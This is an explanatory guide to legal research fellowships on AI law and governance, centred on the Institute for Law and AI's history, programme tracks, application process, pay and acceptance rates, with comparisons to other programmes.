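# Legal research fellowships on AI law and governance

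## What are these fellowships, and how did they begin?

A legal research fellowship on AI is a paid post in which a law student, lawyer or legal scholar spends months or years studying how law should deal with advanced artificial intelligence. Working with a more senior researcher, a fellow studies a question, such as who must pay when an AI system causes harm, and writes up an answer for officials, judges or other scholars. The best-documented programmes belong to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank with hubs in Washington, DC and Cambridge, UK. LawAI, formerly the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), ran its first summer fellowship in 2020. It now runs a seasonal fellowship, a summer or winter post of roughly two to three months. Law schools and other nonprofits now run programmes too. Some of these are academic fellowships, which last a year or more and prepare a scholar to apply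 for law professorships.

Law students have established ways to spend a summer or the first year after graduation. In the United States the usual summer job is at a law firm, where students work on clients' matters while the firm decides whether to hire them, so a summer fellowship competes for the same weeks. The Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), a call for applications, had a July deadline. In the comments, a reader passed on a friend's objection that students at good law schools settle their summer plans well before late June. LPP agreed, and replied that some causes of the delay were outside its control. The next year's call closed on 16 February.

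A judicial clerkship is a post, typically of a year or two, in which a recent graduate helps a judge research and draft decisions. The clerk researches questions raised by the court's cases. A fellow working on AI often has no case to start from, and has to ask how a court would apply to AI the rules that judges made for dangerous animals, defective cars or careless employees.

LawAI's fellows study the law that should govern AI, whereas fellowships and labs with similar names build legal software to improve the practice of law. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* describes a lab that develops and tests AI tools with computer scientists and linguists, and a sister lab that designs AI assistants for legal aid attorneys.

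### Legal careers and legal writing

An American lawyer usually takes a first degree in another subject and then the JD, the standard US law degree, which lasts three years. In much of Europe law is itself a first degree, so a European fellow may be several years younger than an American one at the same stage of training. After graduating, lawyers may clerk for judges, enter private practice, work in government or teach, and many combine these. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), former fellow Alexandra Jumper took a JD at Harvard, clerked for two federal judges in Washington, practised at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner and advised the State Department before joining LawAI. Madalina Nicolai, a former fellow on the European side, took a law degree at Groningen and an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law, at Cambridge, and worked in Brussels for a public affairs consultancy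 and a semiconductor company. A fellowship can therefore come early in a career or interrupt an established one.

A career in law teaching usually moves from a fellowship to an assistant professorship and then to an associate professorship. The legal scholar John Bliss, for example, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard Law School from 2016 to 2018, became an assistant professor at the University of Denver, and was promoted to associate professor in 2024, according to his curriculum vitae (Bliss 2024). People who want this career need publications, which is one reason the form of a fellow's work matters as well as its subject.

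The shortest common form is the memo, which answers a narrow legal question for a particular reader who is often in a hurry. In June 2025, while the US Senate was considering a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, LawAI briefed congressional staff and circulated memos. It also published a commentary arguing that the proposal faced problems under the Byrd Rule, which restricts what senators may put into such a bill. A policy brief or report is broader and is written for officials who have to choose between options. In July 2024, LawAI published one on US agencies' existing powers over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

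Some legal researchers draft laws. LawAI lists model legislation and model regulations among its services to state and federal legislatures in 2025. The drafting must be precise, because a court may later decide a case on a single word.

Legal scholars prize law review articles. Law reviews are scholarly legal journals, usually edited by students in the US, and an article may run to dozens of pages of argument about how doctrine (the body of rules that courts have developed on a question) applies to something new. LawAI's best-known example appeared in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025 and proposed law-following AI, meaning AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their user tells them to.

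When a reader of the 2024 call asked for a collection of the fellows' work, LawAI answered that it had no fixed plan, since fellows might produce publishable research, blog posts, internal write-ups or private pieces for particular recipients. Outsiders who count publications will therefore miss some of the fellows' work, and they can't judge the quality of what stays private.

### Harvard, 2018 to 2020

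LPP began among students and researchers at Harvard Law School, and sources date its origin to 2018, 2019 or 2020. All three years are defensible. When the Legal Priorities Project introduced itself to the public in August 2020, it traced the idea to the autumn of 2018 and to the law school's effective altruism group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good.)

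According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard in 2019 and launched the project with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund (named Jonas Schuett in the early documents). Winter, who still directs the organisation, referred less specifically to "early discussions in 2019" in the 2025 annual report.

LPP's founding is dated to 2020, the year it was publicly announced. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives that year and lists the announcement under 30 August. By then LPP had already registered as a nonprofit, raised money and held a seminar at Harvard Law School.

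The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had also run its first summer fellowship, with six researchers, before its "official launch in late 2020", according to its later overview of its programmes. LPP did not publish its research agenda until January 2021, which may help to explain why the first fellows had so much say over what they studied. In 2020, LPP was also considering founding a centre at a leading law school in the US or UK within two years, but it remained an independent nonprofit, as LawAI still is.

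The founders wanted to establish a field they called legal priorities research. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter said that legal scholars should choose their questions deliberately and state the assumptions behind the choice. He said they should also look for the biggest problems in the world, not just the biggest problems within law, and use law to solve them. LPP based its own choice on longtermism, the view that protecting people far in the future is a key moral priority now. Winter said that the method did not require this view, and that someone with other values could set priorities in the same explicit way.

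Part of LPP's early research tried to show that other lawyers already shared the concern. Winter and Martínez asked legal academics how much their legal systems protect people living at different times, and how much they should. Respondents thought that people living more than a hundred years from now should get roughly as much protection as people get today, and put the actual level at about a third of that. These results are evidence only of what law professors will endorse on a questionnaire, and some of the answers were odd. Respondents rated environmental law as a better way to protect future generations than law as a whole, although environmental law is part of law. Winter called this one of the funniest results and suspected that respondents were making a known reasoning error, judging a specific claim more likely than the general one that contains it.

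In the same interview, Winter made an argument closer to what fellows do now. Winter complained that people discuss new rules for a technology before checking what existing law already requires. The example was endangerment, the part of criminal law that punishes people for creating a risk even if nobody is harmed. A person who sets fire to a house may be punished for the danger to possible occupants even if the house turns out to be empty. Winter suggested that a company that builds transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) without making sure it is safe might already fit that pattern. No court had backed this suggestion, but it turned a vague worry about AI into a question that a lawyer can research.

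In 2020 and 2021, LPP encouraged applicants to propose a topic, and most fellows worked on the one they had proposed. Among the fifteen fellows of 2021, Daniel Bertram studied legal frameworks for extreme climate change. José Villalobos examined whether impact litigation (lawsuits meant to change law or policy well beyond the case at hand) could reduce risks to human survival. Marta Kartawik worked on the economic regulation of AI, including the role of competition agencies. Some work was not closely related to human survival. Colin Bradley had two fellowship projects accepted by leading law reviews, including one on how the US Constitution requires states to count people when they draw electoral districts.

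Influence ran both ways. In August 2020, LPP named four areas of focus: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and extreme climate risk. In its January 2021 agenda, LPP replaced climate risk with research on research itself. Climate returned when LPP chose Bertram's work as a new chapter of the agenda.

Nearly everything known about these years comes from LPP and its staff. The main exception is *Existential Advocacy* (2024), Bliss's article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* and the first empirical study of lawyers who work on risks to humanity's survival. Bliss describes their "priorities methodology", in which they use formal procedures to choose goals and strategies and try to guard against their own cognitive biases. Bliss finds that this methodology is in tension with the wish to mobilise a broader movement of lawyers, and reports the criticism that the lawyers' work draws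 attention away from present injustice. Bliss was not quite an outsider, having carried out the study from within the community and held a senior research fellowship at LPP in 2022–23.

### From future generations to AI

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) lists no research fellowship for 2022. Its main summer event that year was a one-week institute in Oxford for students and people early in their careers. In its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, LPP announced that AI would become more central to its research.

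One was that LPP's researchers now expected transformative AI much sooner than before, a change they admitted in a footnote that they had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. Another was demand, because policymakers and legal academics had begun to take AI seriously after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Specialists had also come to agree more on what might reduce the danger, such as safety tests of models and controls on computing power, so lawyers had definite proposals to work on.

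The remaining reasons concerned longtermism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been a prominent donor to longtermist causes, and its Future Fund had also supported LPP. LPP reported that after the collapse, academics and policymakers became less receptive to work explicitly labelled longtermist. It also thought it had already made much of the general case for protecting future generations, and expected further research on that to yield less and less.

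LPP decided to focus more on US law because it thought that if transformative AI came soon, a US company was more likely to build it. It planned more reports and primers, which reach decision-makers faster than journal articles, and fewer projects like the survey of law professors. It planned to keep the fellowships because it considered the shortage of senior legal researchers who knew the subject its main bottleneck. In early 2022, 79 people applied for its senior posts and it hired one, Matthijs Maas, who had been a summer fellow the year before.

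LawAI now gives a simpler account, which leaves out FTX and the cooler reception of longtermism. In this version, the founders explored problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time", and saw a gap in rigorous research on it. The two accounts are compatible, but the earlier one deserves more weight as an explanation because LPP wrote it while the change was under way and it includes a motive that an organisation has little to gain by inventing.

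LPP's fellowship turned to AI before the organisation changed its name. In 2023 LPP advertised a Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI and asked fellows to choose from a list of topics, ranging from liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) to the design of an international AI organisation. It would consider proposals on other existential risks only in exceptional cases, so a project like Bertram's on climate would have needed an exception. A few months earlier, LPP had explained that a list would make decision-makers more likely to use the research. The list also gave fellows less independence. One 2021 fellow had singled out the freedom to pursue their own research as a surprise. The 2024 call relaxed the rule slightly, so that fellows would settle on a question with their supervisor and could suggest their own topics, provided these dealt with risks from transformative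 AI.

That call, dated 7 February 2024 on the EA Forum, introduced the organisation as "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)". LawAI explains why it changed its name but not when. The change probably came in the ten weeks before the call, because an entry dated 28 November 2023 in the EA Forum's list of posts still links to LPP's old website.

The vocabulary changed with the name. LPP had described its purpose as protecting future generations and mitigating existential risk, and the 2023 call was still for people who wanted to reduce existential risks from AI, while the 2024 call referred to risks from transformative AI. LawAI now describes its purpose as promoting "security, welfare, and the rule of law" while AI advances, an aim that a lawyer with no interest in longtermism could share. Some of this change must reflect the narrower subject. Some of it is what one would expect if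 the organisation had found the older language unwelcome, although LawAI has not given that reason.

LPP had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff at the start of 2023. By the end of 2025, LawAI had 28 staff in three research teams. Each summer fellow joins one team's track.

The US Law and Policy team works on current American policy debates. It studies what powers regulators have and lack, how the amount of computing power behind a model might trigger rules, and how existing liability and insurance law would handle harm from AI. Its work on the Senate moratorium is typical in that the question came from a bill and the answer was useful only if it arrived before the vote.

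The EU Law team focuses on the European Union's AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose models and their enforcement. In early 2026, the team and the University of Cambridge began publishing a legal commentary, a reference work that explains a law's provisions and how to interpret them. Fellows seem to have contributed to it, since a member of the 2025 group said the commentary's review process had improved their reasoning and writing.

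Legal Frontiers develops ideas for problems that its staff expect but that legislators have mostly not addressed. The team produced the idea of law-following AI, a proposal for AI agents that obey international treaties, and a proposed framework for international AI governance called Chips for Peace. Fellows on this track have also worked outside law. Henry Thompson, an economist in the 2025 group, built a simple model to examine whether budgets and government sanctions could make AI agents with alien goals behave normally. Of the three teams, Legal Frontiers is the closest to the old LPP because it starts by forecasting what will matter and then asks what law could do about it.

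## Which programmes exist, and whom is each one for?

LawAI offers both two-day and two-year options for lawyers who want to work on the law of advanced AI. Job titles do not reliably indicate how long a post lasts. At LawAI, a seasonal fellow stays about ten weeks, a Research Scholar stays one year, and a Research Fellow holds a long-term staff job. LawAI designed the seasonal fellowship and the Research Scholar post for people who want to enter the field.

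Titles can also suggest that a programme is about AI governance when it isn't. The fellow in Stanford Law School's *Research Fellowship in AI and the Law* builds statistical models and manages datasets for projects such as finding the contract language that leads to lawsuits. WashU Law's *AI Fellowship Program* gives students at Washington University in St. Louis practice with legal technology.

### Short introductions

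LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI* invites applications from US lawyers, law students and academics, including people who know little about AI. LawAI pays for flights, rooms and meals. The 2026 institute, for about 90 people, ran from the evening of 15 July to the morning of 18 July in Warrenton, Virginia. The 2025 institute was a day longer and had room for about 80.

Participants hear talks and put questions to researchers, practitioners and policymakers. Subjects range from how to do legal analysis of a fast-changing technology to liability insurance and the regulation of compute (the computing power that AI models need). One speaker in 2025 had worked on export controls at the National Security Council. LawAI also arranges small groups to suit people's backgrounds. Anyone with a working paper or a half-formed idea can present it in a lightning talk for comments, but nobody has to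 write anything. The institute is much closer to a conference than to a research post, and it is probably most useful for finding out, without much commitment, whether the field is interesting and for meeting people who already work in it.

LawAI's *Summer School on Law-Following AI* is smaller and narrower. It first ran on 9 and 10 June 2026 in Cambridge, UK, with 10 to 15 places for undergraduates, graduate students and recent graduates in law, AI and related fields. Participants discussed which laws an AI agent should follow, how strictly it should follow them, and how it should judge beforehand whether an action is likely to be illegal. LawAI provided meals and said it might help with travel costs for those whose universities could not pay. Immediately afterwards, LawAI and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hosted the *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* for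 scholars and technologists who wanted to work on those questions rather than learn about them. Applicants used one form for both events. The summer school suits students who want to learn about LawAI's own research agenda rather than survey the field.

Universities run short courses too. UC Law SF's *Law & Artificial Intelligence Certificate* is for legal and compliance professionals who advise clients on AI rules in several countries. In the school's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026), LexLab's director, Drew Amerson, traced its AI training to a plan to reach practising lawyers as well as students. Université Côte d'Azur's *DL4T 2026 Summer School* (2026) was a free week-long course in early June that ended with two days in the mountain village of Saint-Martin-Vésubie. It was mainly for the university's law students in Nice but was open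 to anyone interested in law and AI.

Two other organisations train people in AI policy. The *Artificial Intelligence* page of CIPIT, a centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes an AI Policy Fellowship for policymakers, regulators and civil servants who deal with technology governance or public-sector AI projects. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society organisation, runs an AI Policy Clinic. Its *FALL 2025 Research Group* included a legal group on US AI law and teams on the European Union, the Council of Europe and the United Nations.

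### A summer or winter of research

LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* are the best-known route for lawyers who want to produce research, which takes more time than a course allows. The deadline for next summer's US track is 29 January 2027. LawAI added a winter round in 2026.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a comparable programme, the *AI and Society Fellowship*, for the first time in 2026. It lasted from 1 June to 21 August and was for scholars of law, economics, international relations and neighbouring fields. Professors of any rank could apply, and so could people with a PhD or JD, students working towards one, and researchers with equivalent experience. All applicants needed a record of good research, though not necessarily on AI.

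Center for AI Safety fellows received $25,000, flights, and lunch and dinner at the office. The stipend works out to about $2,080 a week over twelve weeks, almost exactly LawAI's weekly rate in Washington. However, LawAI gives fellows who move to Washington an extra $10,000, while the Center's fellows normally pay for housing in San Francisco out of the stipend.

CAIS gives its fellows more independence than LawAI does. A LawAI fellow joins one of the three teams, while a CAIS fellow arrives with a proposal and sets the direction, with advice from CAIS staff and outside academics. CAIS prefers projects that can produce results within three to six months, because it thinks early work can have an outsized influence on a young field. By the end of August, a fellow should have presented an interim result at a workshop, and that result should be one that could grow into an article, a blog post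 or a lecture series.

The record for lawyers has only just begun, so the main evidence that this can work is a fellowship of similar size that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran for philosophers in 2023. CAIS credits it with more than 25 papers, a special issue of a leading journal and a forthcoming book with Oxford University Press. That is a lot of work, but the figures are CAIS's own, and it is hard to know how many of the papers the philosophers would have written anyway.

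The Vista Institute for AI Policy offers a fellowship for students and recent graduates. According to Granted AI, an online directory of grants, most fellows come through Vista's courses and its AI Law and Policy Workshop, but Vista also accepts unsolicited applications with a strong project proposal. Some fellows do independent research with a mentor, on subjects such as liability for AI harms or how countries' AI rules compare.

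Other fellows assist a law professor. Granted AI reports that in autumn 2024 Vista sponsored one fellow to work for the professors Matthew Tokson and Yonathan Arbel, and another to work for Gabriel Weil. An assistant has less say over the topic than an independent fellow, but sees how an experienced scholar builds an article and may come away with a useful reference. Selecting fellows through courses lets Vista see how someone thinks over several weeks and lets the student drop out without losing much, but it puts good applicants who have never heard of the courses at a disadvantage.

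ILINA, in Kenya, runs a Junior Research Fellowship for recent African graduates. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, learned the field partly at LawAI. As a fellow there, he worked on an AI governance project under Cullen O'Keefe, who helped launch the Legal Priorities Project (*Cecil Abungu*, LawAI past fellows page). Now a LawAI affiliate, he has law degrees from Strathmore and Harvard and researches liability for highly capable AI (*Cecil Abungu*, LawAI current affiliates page).

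ILINA's Junior Research Fellowship has two stages. In 2026, fellows attended weekly seminars from April to June, then spent at least 20 hours a week on a project from August to November. The work is remote, with occasional meetings in person, so fellows don't need to live in Nairobi. These terms come from *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-generated listing on an effective altruism website, so applicants should check them with ILINA.

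The stipend was $5,000, or about $14 an hour for the project stage alone. It may rise to $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. Abungu requested money for the increase on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, and a funder approved the grant.

ILINA's main attraction for lawyers is its choice of research questions. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, several of them legal. One concerns countries that borrow from the EU's AI Act and must adapt it to regulators with different resources and goals. Another concerns whistleblowers. The law may protect an employee who reports a danger only if the employee had a "reasonable belief" in it, and ILINA wants to know what counts as reasonable when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

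Few other programmes are likely to accept a lawyer whose legal education is entirely African. LawAI expects applicants to know US, EU or UK law and rarely makes exceptions. ILINA has no such rule, and its governance track is open to humanities and social science graduates generally. Gathoni Ireri, one of ILINA's junior research scholars, has a degree in psychology, according to a short Tech Policy Press profile, *Gathoni Ireri*.

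Lawyers can also apply to AI policy fellowships that don't focus on law. The *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), opens with two weeks in Washington, from 22 February to 5 March 2027, where fellows meet their supervisors and learn about AI systems and policy. A lawyer there would work among people from other professions, which is good preparation for a government job but less so for writing doctrinal articles.

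### A year as a visiting researcher

LawAI's Research Scholars are full-time visitors who stay for one year. In the 2026 round, LawAI offered $100,000 to $140,000 to Research Scholars and $125,000 to $175,000 to Senior Research Scholars, with more for exceptional candidates, such as people with over ten years' experience in federal agencies. Scholars could work remotely, but LawAI encouraged them to work from its Cambridge office. Applications closed on 26 April.

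Scholars write papers and reports, comment on draft laws, answer requests from governments and sometimes supervise seasonal fellows. LawAI looks for people who keep asking "But who actually cares about this answer?" and who say how sure they are of their conclusions. Most strong candidates have a JD or its equivalent. LawAI accepts both newcomers to AI and established experts, and adjusts the supervision to suit. According to an earlier LawAI advertisement, *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)*, as a rough guide, people with a graduate degree and under five years of relevant experience could expect the junior title, and people with ten years or more would probably get the senior one.

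LawAI's selection process begins with an application form and a 15-minute conversation about the candidate's views on AI and its effects on society. Those who pass take a work test of about two hours that imitates the job, then discuss their research interests with staff. Finally, LawAI checks references before making an offer.

Between the two advertisements, the top of the senior salary range rose from $154,000 to $175,000, and the post became more like an ordinary job. The earlier post was fully remote, and LawAI promised scholars freedom to pursue a wide range of work and mentoring on many topics. In 2026, candidates chose either US law and policy or EU law. LawAI does not let scholars on the EU side hold another job, because some of their work is legal analysis for governments and international organisations, which set the questions and may need answers quickly. The EU side may therefore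 not suit a lawyer who wants a quiet year of writing.

Other nonprofits have similar posts. Raqda Sayidali is a Legal Research Fellow at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, according to Tech Policy Press, and maps the channels and legal protections for AI whistleblowers in the US, the UK and the EU. Sayidali also works on liability as a research scholar at ILINA.

### Posts for future and current law professors

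A separate group of posts is for lawyers who want to teach, and leaves most of the fellow's time for writing academic articles. LawAI's two-year academic fellowship pays $130,000 a year. The University of Alabama School of Law has created a one-year AI Risk Governance fellowship, renewable once, and the University of Texas has an AI Innovation and Law Fellow, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal association.

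The Center for Law and AI Risk (CLAIR) runs a writers' retreat, which suits people who have already started an article and need time and colleagues to improve it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is one of CLAIR's directors. Forethought's page *Peter Salib* also lists him as an adviser to CAIS, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI and a visiting scholar at Forethought.

Holding several posts, as Salib does, is common in this field. Arbel leads the Alabama initiative and had a Vista fellow as an assistant in 2024, and Abungu coordinates ILINA and is a LawAI affiliate. So many of the programmes belong to one small network. A fellow who does well at one host will find it easier to move to the next, but someone who wants to hear serious disagreement with the network's view of AI risk may not find it by changing hosts.

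### The main programmes compared

| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Who may apply | Expected output | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI Summer Institute | Three nights in July | Travel, room and meals | Warrenton, Virginia | US lawyers, law students and academics | None; optional short talk | Closed 8 May 2026 |
| LawAI Summer School on Law-Following AI | Two days in June | Meals; travel help for some | Cambridge, UK | Early-stage scholars in law, AI and related fields | None; seminar discussion | Closed 6 March 2026 |
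| Université Côte d'Azur summer school | Six days in June | None; free to attend | Nice and Saint-Martin-Vésubie | Its law students and anyone interested | None; coursework only | 2026 session over |
| LawAI seasonal fellowship | About ten weeks | $1,800–$2,000 or £1,000 a week; relocation money on some tracks | Washington, Cambridge or remote | Students, lawyers and academics, mostly with US, EU or UK law | Research in varying forms | US and Legal Frontiers tracks close 29 January 2027 |
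| Center for AI Safety AI and Society Fellowship | Twelve weeks | $25,000, flights and office meals | San Francisco | Professors, and holders of or students for a PhD or JD | Interim result and a talk | 2026 round over |
| Vista fellowship (Granted AI) | Unclear | Not published | Unclear | Students and recent graduates | Own research, or help with a professor's | Mostly through Vista's courses; some direct |
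| ILINA *Junior Research Fellowship* | Three months of seminars, four of research | $5,000 in 2026 | Remote, with some meetings | Recent African graduates | A research project | Closed 27 February 2026 |
| LawAI Research Scholar | One year | $100,000–$175,000 | Cambridge, UK, or remote | People with a JD or equivalent | Papers, reports and advice to governments | Closed 26 April 2026 |
| LawAI academic fellowship | Two years | $130,000 a year | Unclear | Future US law professors | Law journal articles | Closed |

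### Which programme suits which applicant?

An American law student with a summer job at a firm can still attend the Summer Institute, which took only two working days in 2026. LawAI's seasonal fellowship is the natural first choice for a student who has the summer free and has studied US or EU law. It requires no earlier work on AI, it includes supervision, and its January deadline leaves rejected applicants time to make other plans.

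The CAIS fellowship is harder to fit into a student's timetable. A University of North Carolina job board posted the notice on 22 March 2026, and CAIS promised decisions by mid-April, when many law students have already made their summer plans. JD students may apply, but CAIS asks for a research record, which favours people who have published. The programme seems best suited to a professor of law or economics who has tenure or something close to it, already has a question about AI, and wants to spend three months among people who know the technology.

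One of Vista's courses is a good option for students with no publications and no clear topic, because taking a course is the usual way into the fellowship. ILINA is the obvious choice for a recent graduate in Africa, and its part-time hours leave room for other paid work.

The Research Scholar post suits a practising lawyer who can leave a job for a year, especially one with a background in administrative law, insurance or legislative drafting. The post ends after twelve months, so leaving a job for it is a risk, and a lawyer who isn't ready for that could try the Summer Institute first. The academic posts are a better fit for those who want to become professors, because memos for governments, however useful, do little for an academic application.

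Lawyers who trained outside the US, Europe and Africa have the fewest options. CAIS doesn't require knowledge of any particular country's law and can arrange visas, but it wants that research record. LawAI accepts equivalent qualifications from other countries, so a mid-career lawyer in Brazil or India could apply to be a Research Scholar, but would spend the year on American or European law.

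## How are fellows chosen, paid and trained?

A law student who wants to spend the summer of 2027 at LawAI has to apply by 29 January and should get an answer in March. The form and two interviews take under two hours, not counting preparation. Successful applicants work with a mentor for ten weeks, and those who move to Washington for the US track receive $30,000.

### Applying for summer 2027

Suppose a second-year JD student in Chicago wants to research who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. The student must first choose a track, which determines the dates, location and pay.

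| | US Law and Policy | EU Law | Legal Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14 June to 20 August | 28 June to 3 September | 14 June to 20 August |
| Usual place | Washington | Cambridge, UK | Remote, with the option of either office |
| Shared week | Washington, 21–25 June | Cambridge, 5–9 July | Washington, 21–25 June |
| Weekly pay | $2,000 | £1,000 | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU |
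| Relocation money | $10,000 | £7,000 | Possible, depending on the place |
| Legal background | US legal study or comparable work | Any background in law | Usually US, EU or UK law; some non-lawyers |
| Asynchronous interview | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Interview with a researcher | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 30–45 minutes |
| Decision | Mid-March | End of March | End of March |

LawAI lets people apply for several tracks, with a separate application for each, so the student could reasonably try both US Law and Policy and Legal Frontiers. LawAI expects the US form to take about 20 minutes. The student then completes an asynchronous interview, without a live interviewer, about how they see AI developing and what that means for society, law and policy. On the EU track, LawAI also uses this interview to learn about applicants' motivation and past research.

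The student then talks to a member of the research staff about their interests, their goals and whether the programme suits them. LawAI lists no work test for seasonal fellows, although applicants for Research Scholar positions must take one. It gives rejected applicants no individual feedback, because there are too many of them.

LawAI gives two different rules about experience for the EU track. In its general FAQ, it asks applicants for legal experience gained by studying or working in the EU. On the track's own page, it asks for a background in law and calls EU law experience "desirable but not required". The track page is the better guide because it sets out the 2027 terms in detail. The FAQ may be out of date, since in the 2026 round LawAI still wanted a strong understanding of the EU law that applies to AI.

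LawAI now spends less time talking to each candidate, probably because of the number of applications. In 2025, it gave US applicants an exploratory interview of about 30 minutes and then a research interview of 40 to 60 minutes. The exploratory interview has since become asynchronous, and on the EU track the research interview has shrunk from an hour in 2026 to half an hour. LawAI also tells EU applicants that it may use AI tools to help review applications at any stage, though staff make every decision.

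LawAI's predecessor, LPP, said more about what it looked for in applicants. In 2023, it asked them four questions, each with a 750-character limit: how well they knew the debate about existential risk from AI, why they wanted to work on it, which topics they preferred, and what careers they were considering. It wanted good writers who could work with little supervision and were willing to take existential risk seriously. LawAI still asks for applicants' views on AI but doesn't publish how it judges those views, so applicants who think people exaggerate the dangers can't tell from the published terms whether saying so would count against them.

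### Ten weeks in Washington, Cambridge or at home

If the student from Chicago gets a place on the US track, they will start work in Washington on 14 June. The student and a mentor will agree on a topic. LawAI gives US fellows considerable freedom to choose what form their work takes, so the student could write a policy brief or start a law review article. Some fellows spend the whole summer on one long piece, while others do legal research for several staff projects. Some may also help advise officials or companies.

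EU fellows have less choice. The team's priorities and the fellow's expertise shape both the topic and the kind of output, and a fellow may choose an existing project. This is because the team works on a single statute, and the timing of its research questions depends on how enforcement proceeds. For Legal Frontiers, LawAI asks applicants who strongly prefer one type of project to say so in the application, so that it can check whether it can support them.

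Fellows on every track work full time. They attend team meetings, present their projects now and then, and comment on one another's work.

The shared week is the second week of the programme on all three tracks, which leaves fellows eight weeks to use any advice and contacts they gain from it. According to LawAI, the 2025 speakers included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Max Katz, a policy adviser in the US Senate. LawAI pays for travel, rooms and meals for fellows who come from elsewhere. Legal Frontiers fellows also get a paid trip to Cambridge for the 2027 Workshop on Law-Following AI.

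By 20 August the student should have produced some work, even if it is a draft. EU fellows can ask to stay for up to five more weeks. LawAI also mentions grants for follow-up work and jobs, but doesn't promise either.

The programme used to be much more flexible about where and when fellows worked. In 2023, fellows worked remotely for 8 to 12 weeks between July and October, and students could go part-time once classes resumed. In 2025, the US track was still remote by default and had two start dates. LawAI now argues that much of the value of the US and EU tracks comes from working alongside staff and meeting the policy people around them. That is plausible for someone learning by apprenticeship, since a fellow in the next room can ask questions too small for a scheduled call. But working in person makes the programme harder to join for people who can't move for a summer. LawAI considers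 remote work case by case for those with compelling reasons, such as family commitments.

The first winter fellowship kept more of the old flexibility. It ran from 26 January to 8 May 2026, and applications closed on 12 October 2025. LawAI let US fellows start late or finish early as long as they worked full time for at least eight weeks in a row. They worked remotely, and LawAI offered to pay for up to a week of travel to meet staff or attend events. LawAI was willing to work around academic commitments, but the fellowship overlapped with most of the spring term at American law schools, so it probably suited graduates and working lawyers better than JD students.

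### What fellows earn

A US fellow who moves to Washington in 2027 will receive ten weekly payments of $2,000, plus $10,000 for relocation and housing, for a total of $30,000. An EU fellow who moves to Cambridge will receive £10,000 in weekly payments, plus £7,000 for relocation, for a total of £17,000. Both relocation payments are taxable, but fellows don't have to produce receipts and can keep whatever they don't spend. A US fellow who already lives in Washington gets $20,000, and a Legal Frontiers fellow working from home in the US gets $18,000. LawAI may pay more to people with exceptional experience.

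Pay has risen quickly. In 2023 and 2024, fellows received $10,000 whether they worked eight weeks or twelve, so the longest fellowships paid about $830 a week. In 2025, LawAI switched to paying $1,500 a week on the US and Legal Frontiers tracks. LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* (2026), a job advertisement, listed pay of $1,500 to $2,400 a week, depending on the track, the fellow's seniority and whether the work was remote.

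US fellows in the winter round received $1,500 a week, or $12,000 for the eight-week minimum and $22,500 for all fifteen weeks. On the winter Legal Frontiers track, LawAI offered fellows in Europe €1,000 a week and up to €1,000 more for living costs if they worked in Cambridge.

Large American law firms still pay far more. In June 2026, Milbank raised its starting salary from $225,000 to $235,000 a year, and Edelman's *Memorandum to Associates* (2026) announced the same increase from 1 July for summer associates, the students who work at the firm over the summer. At the new rate, a student earns about $4,500 a week, or $45,000 over ten weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026) reported that more than a dozen firms had adopted Milbank's scale within two weeks. Skadden's *Associate Salary Information* lists the older rate of $225,000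 for summer associates, about $4,300 a week.

A fellow who relocates to Washington therefore gets about two-thirds of what a summer at Milbank pays, and a fellow who doesn't relocate gets less than half. The $10,000 paid in 2023 would be less than a quarter. LawAI has narrowed the gap enough that a student with ordinary living costs can afford the fellowship, but a student with large loans still gives up at least $15,000 and the chance of a permanent job at the firm by choosing it.

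### How many people get in?

LPP chose 6 of 72 applicants (8%) in 2020 and 15 of 148 (10%) in 2021.

The 2023 round attracted 864 applications even though it opened late. When a reader complained that the July deadline came too late for American law students, LPP said it had gone ahead because the funder would pay only if LPP found suitable applicants, so a failed round would have wasted little more than the time spent advertising it. LPP also said that students outside the US could still apply, that a successful round would make it easier to raise money early the next time, and that 122 of the applications had come from the US.

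That was a sensible bet, but the figures only partly address the complaint, because 122 American applications don't show how many of the strongest candidates never applied. The reader had noticed a similar problem with an LPP writing competition a year earlier. Every summer deadline since has been in January or February.

LPP didn't say how many fellows it took in 2023. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recommended a grant of $75,000 for the programme. If LPP had no other money for the programme, the grant would have paid for seven stipends, or fewer than one for every hundred applications.

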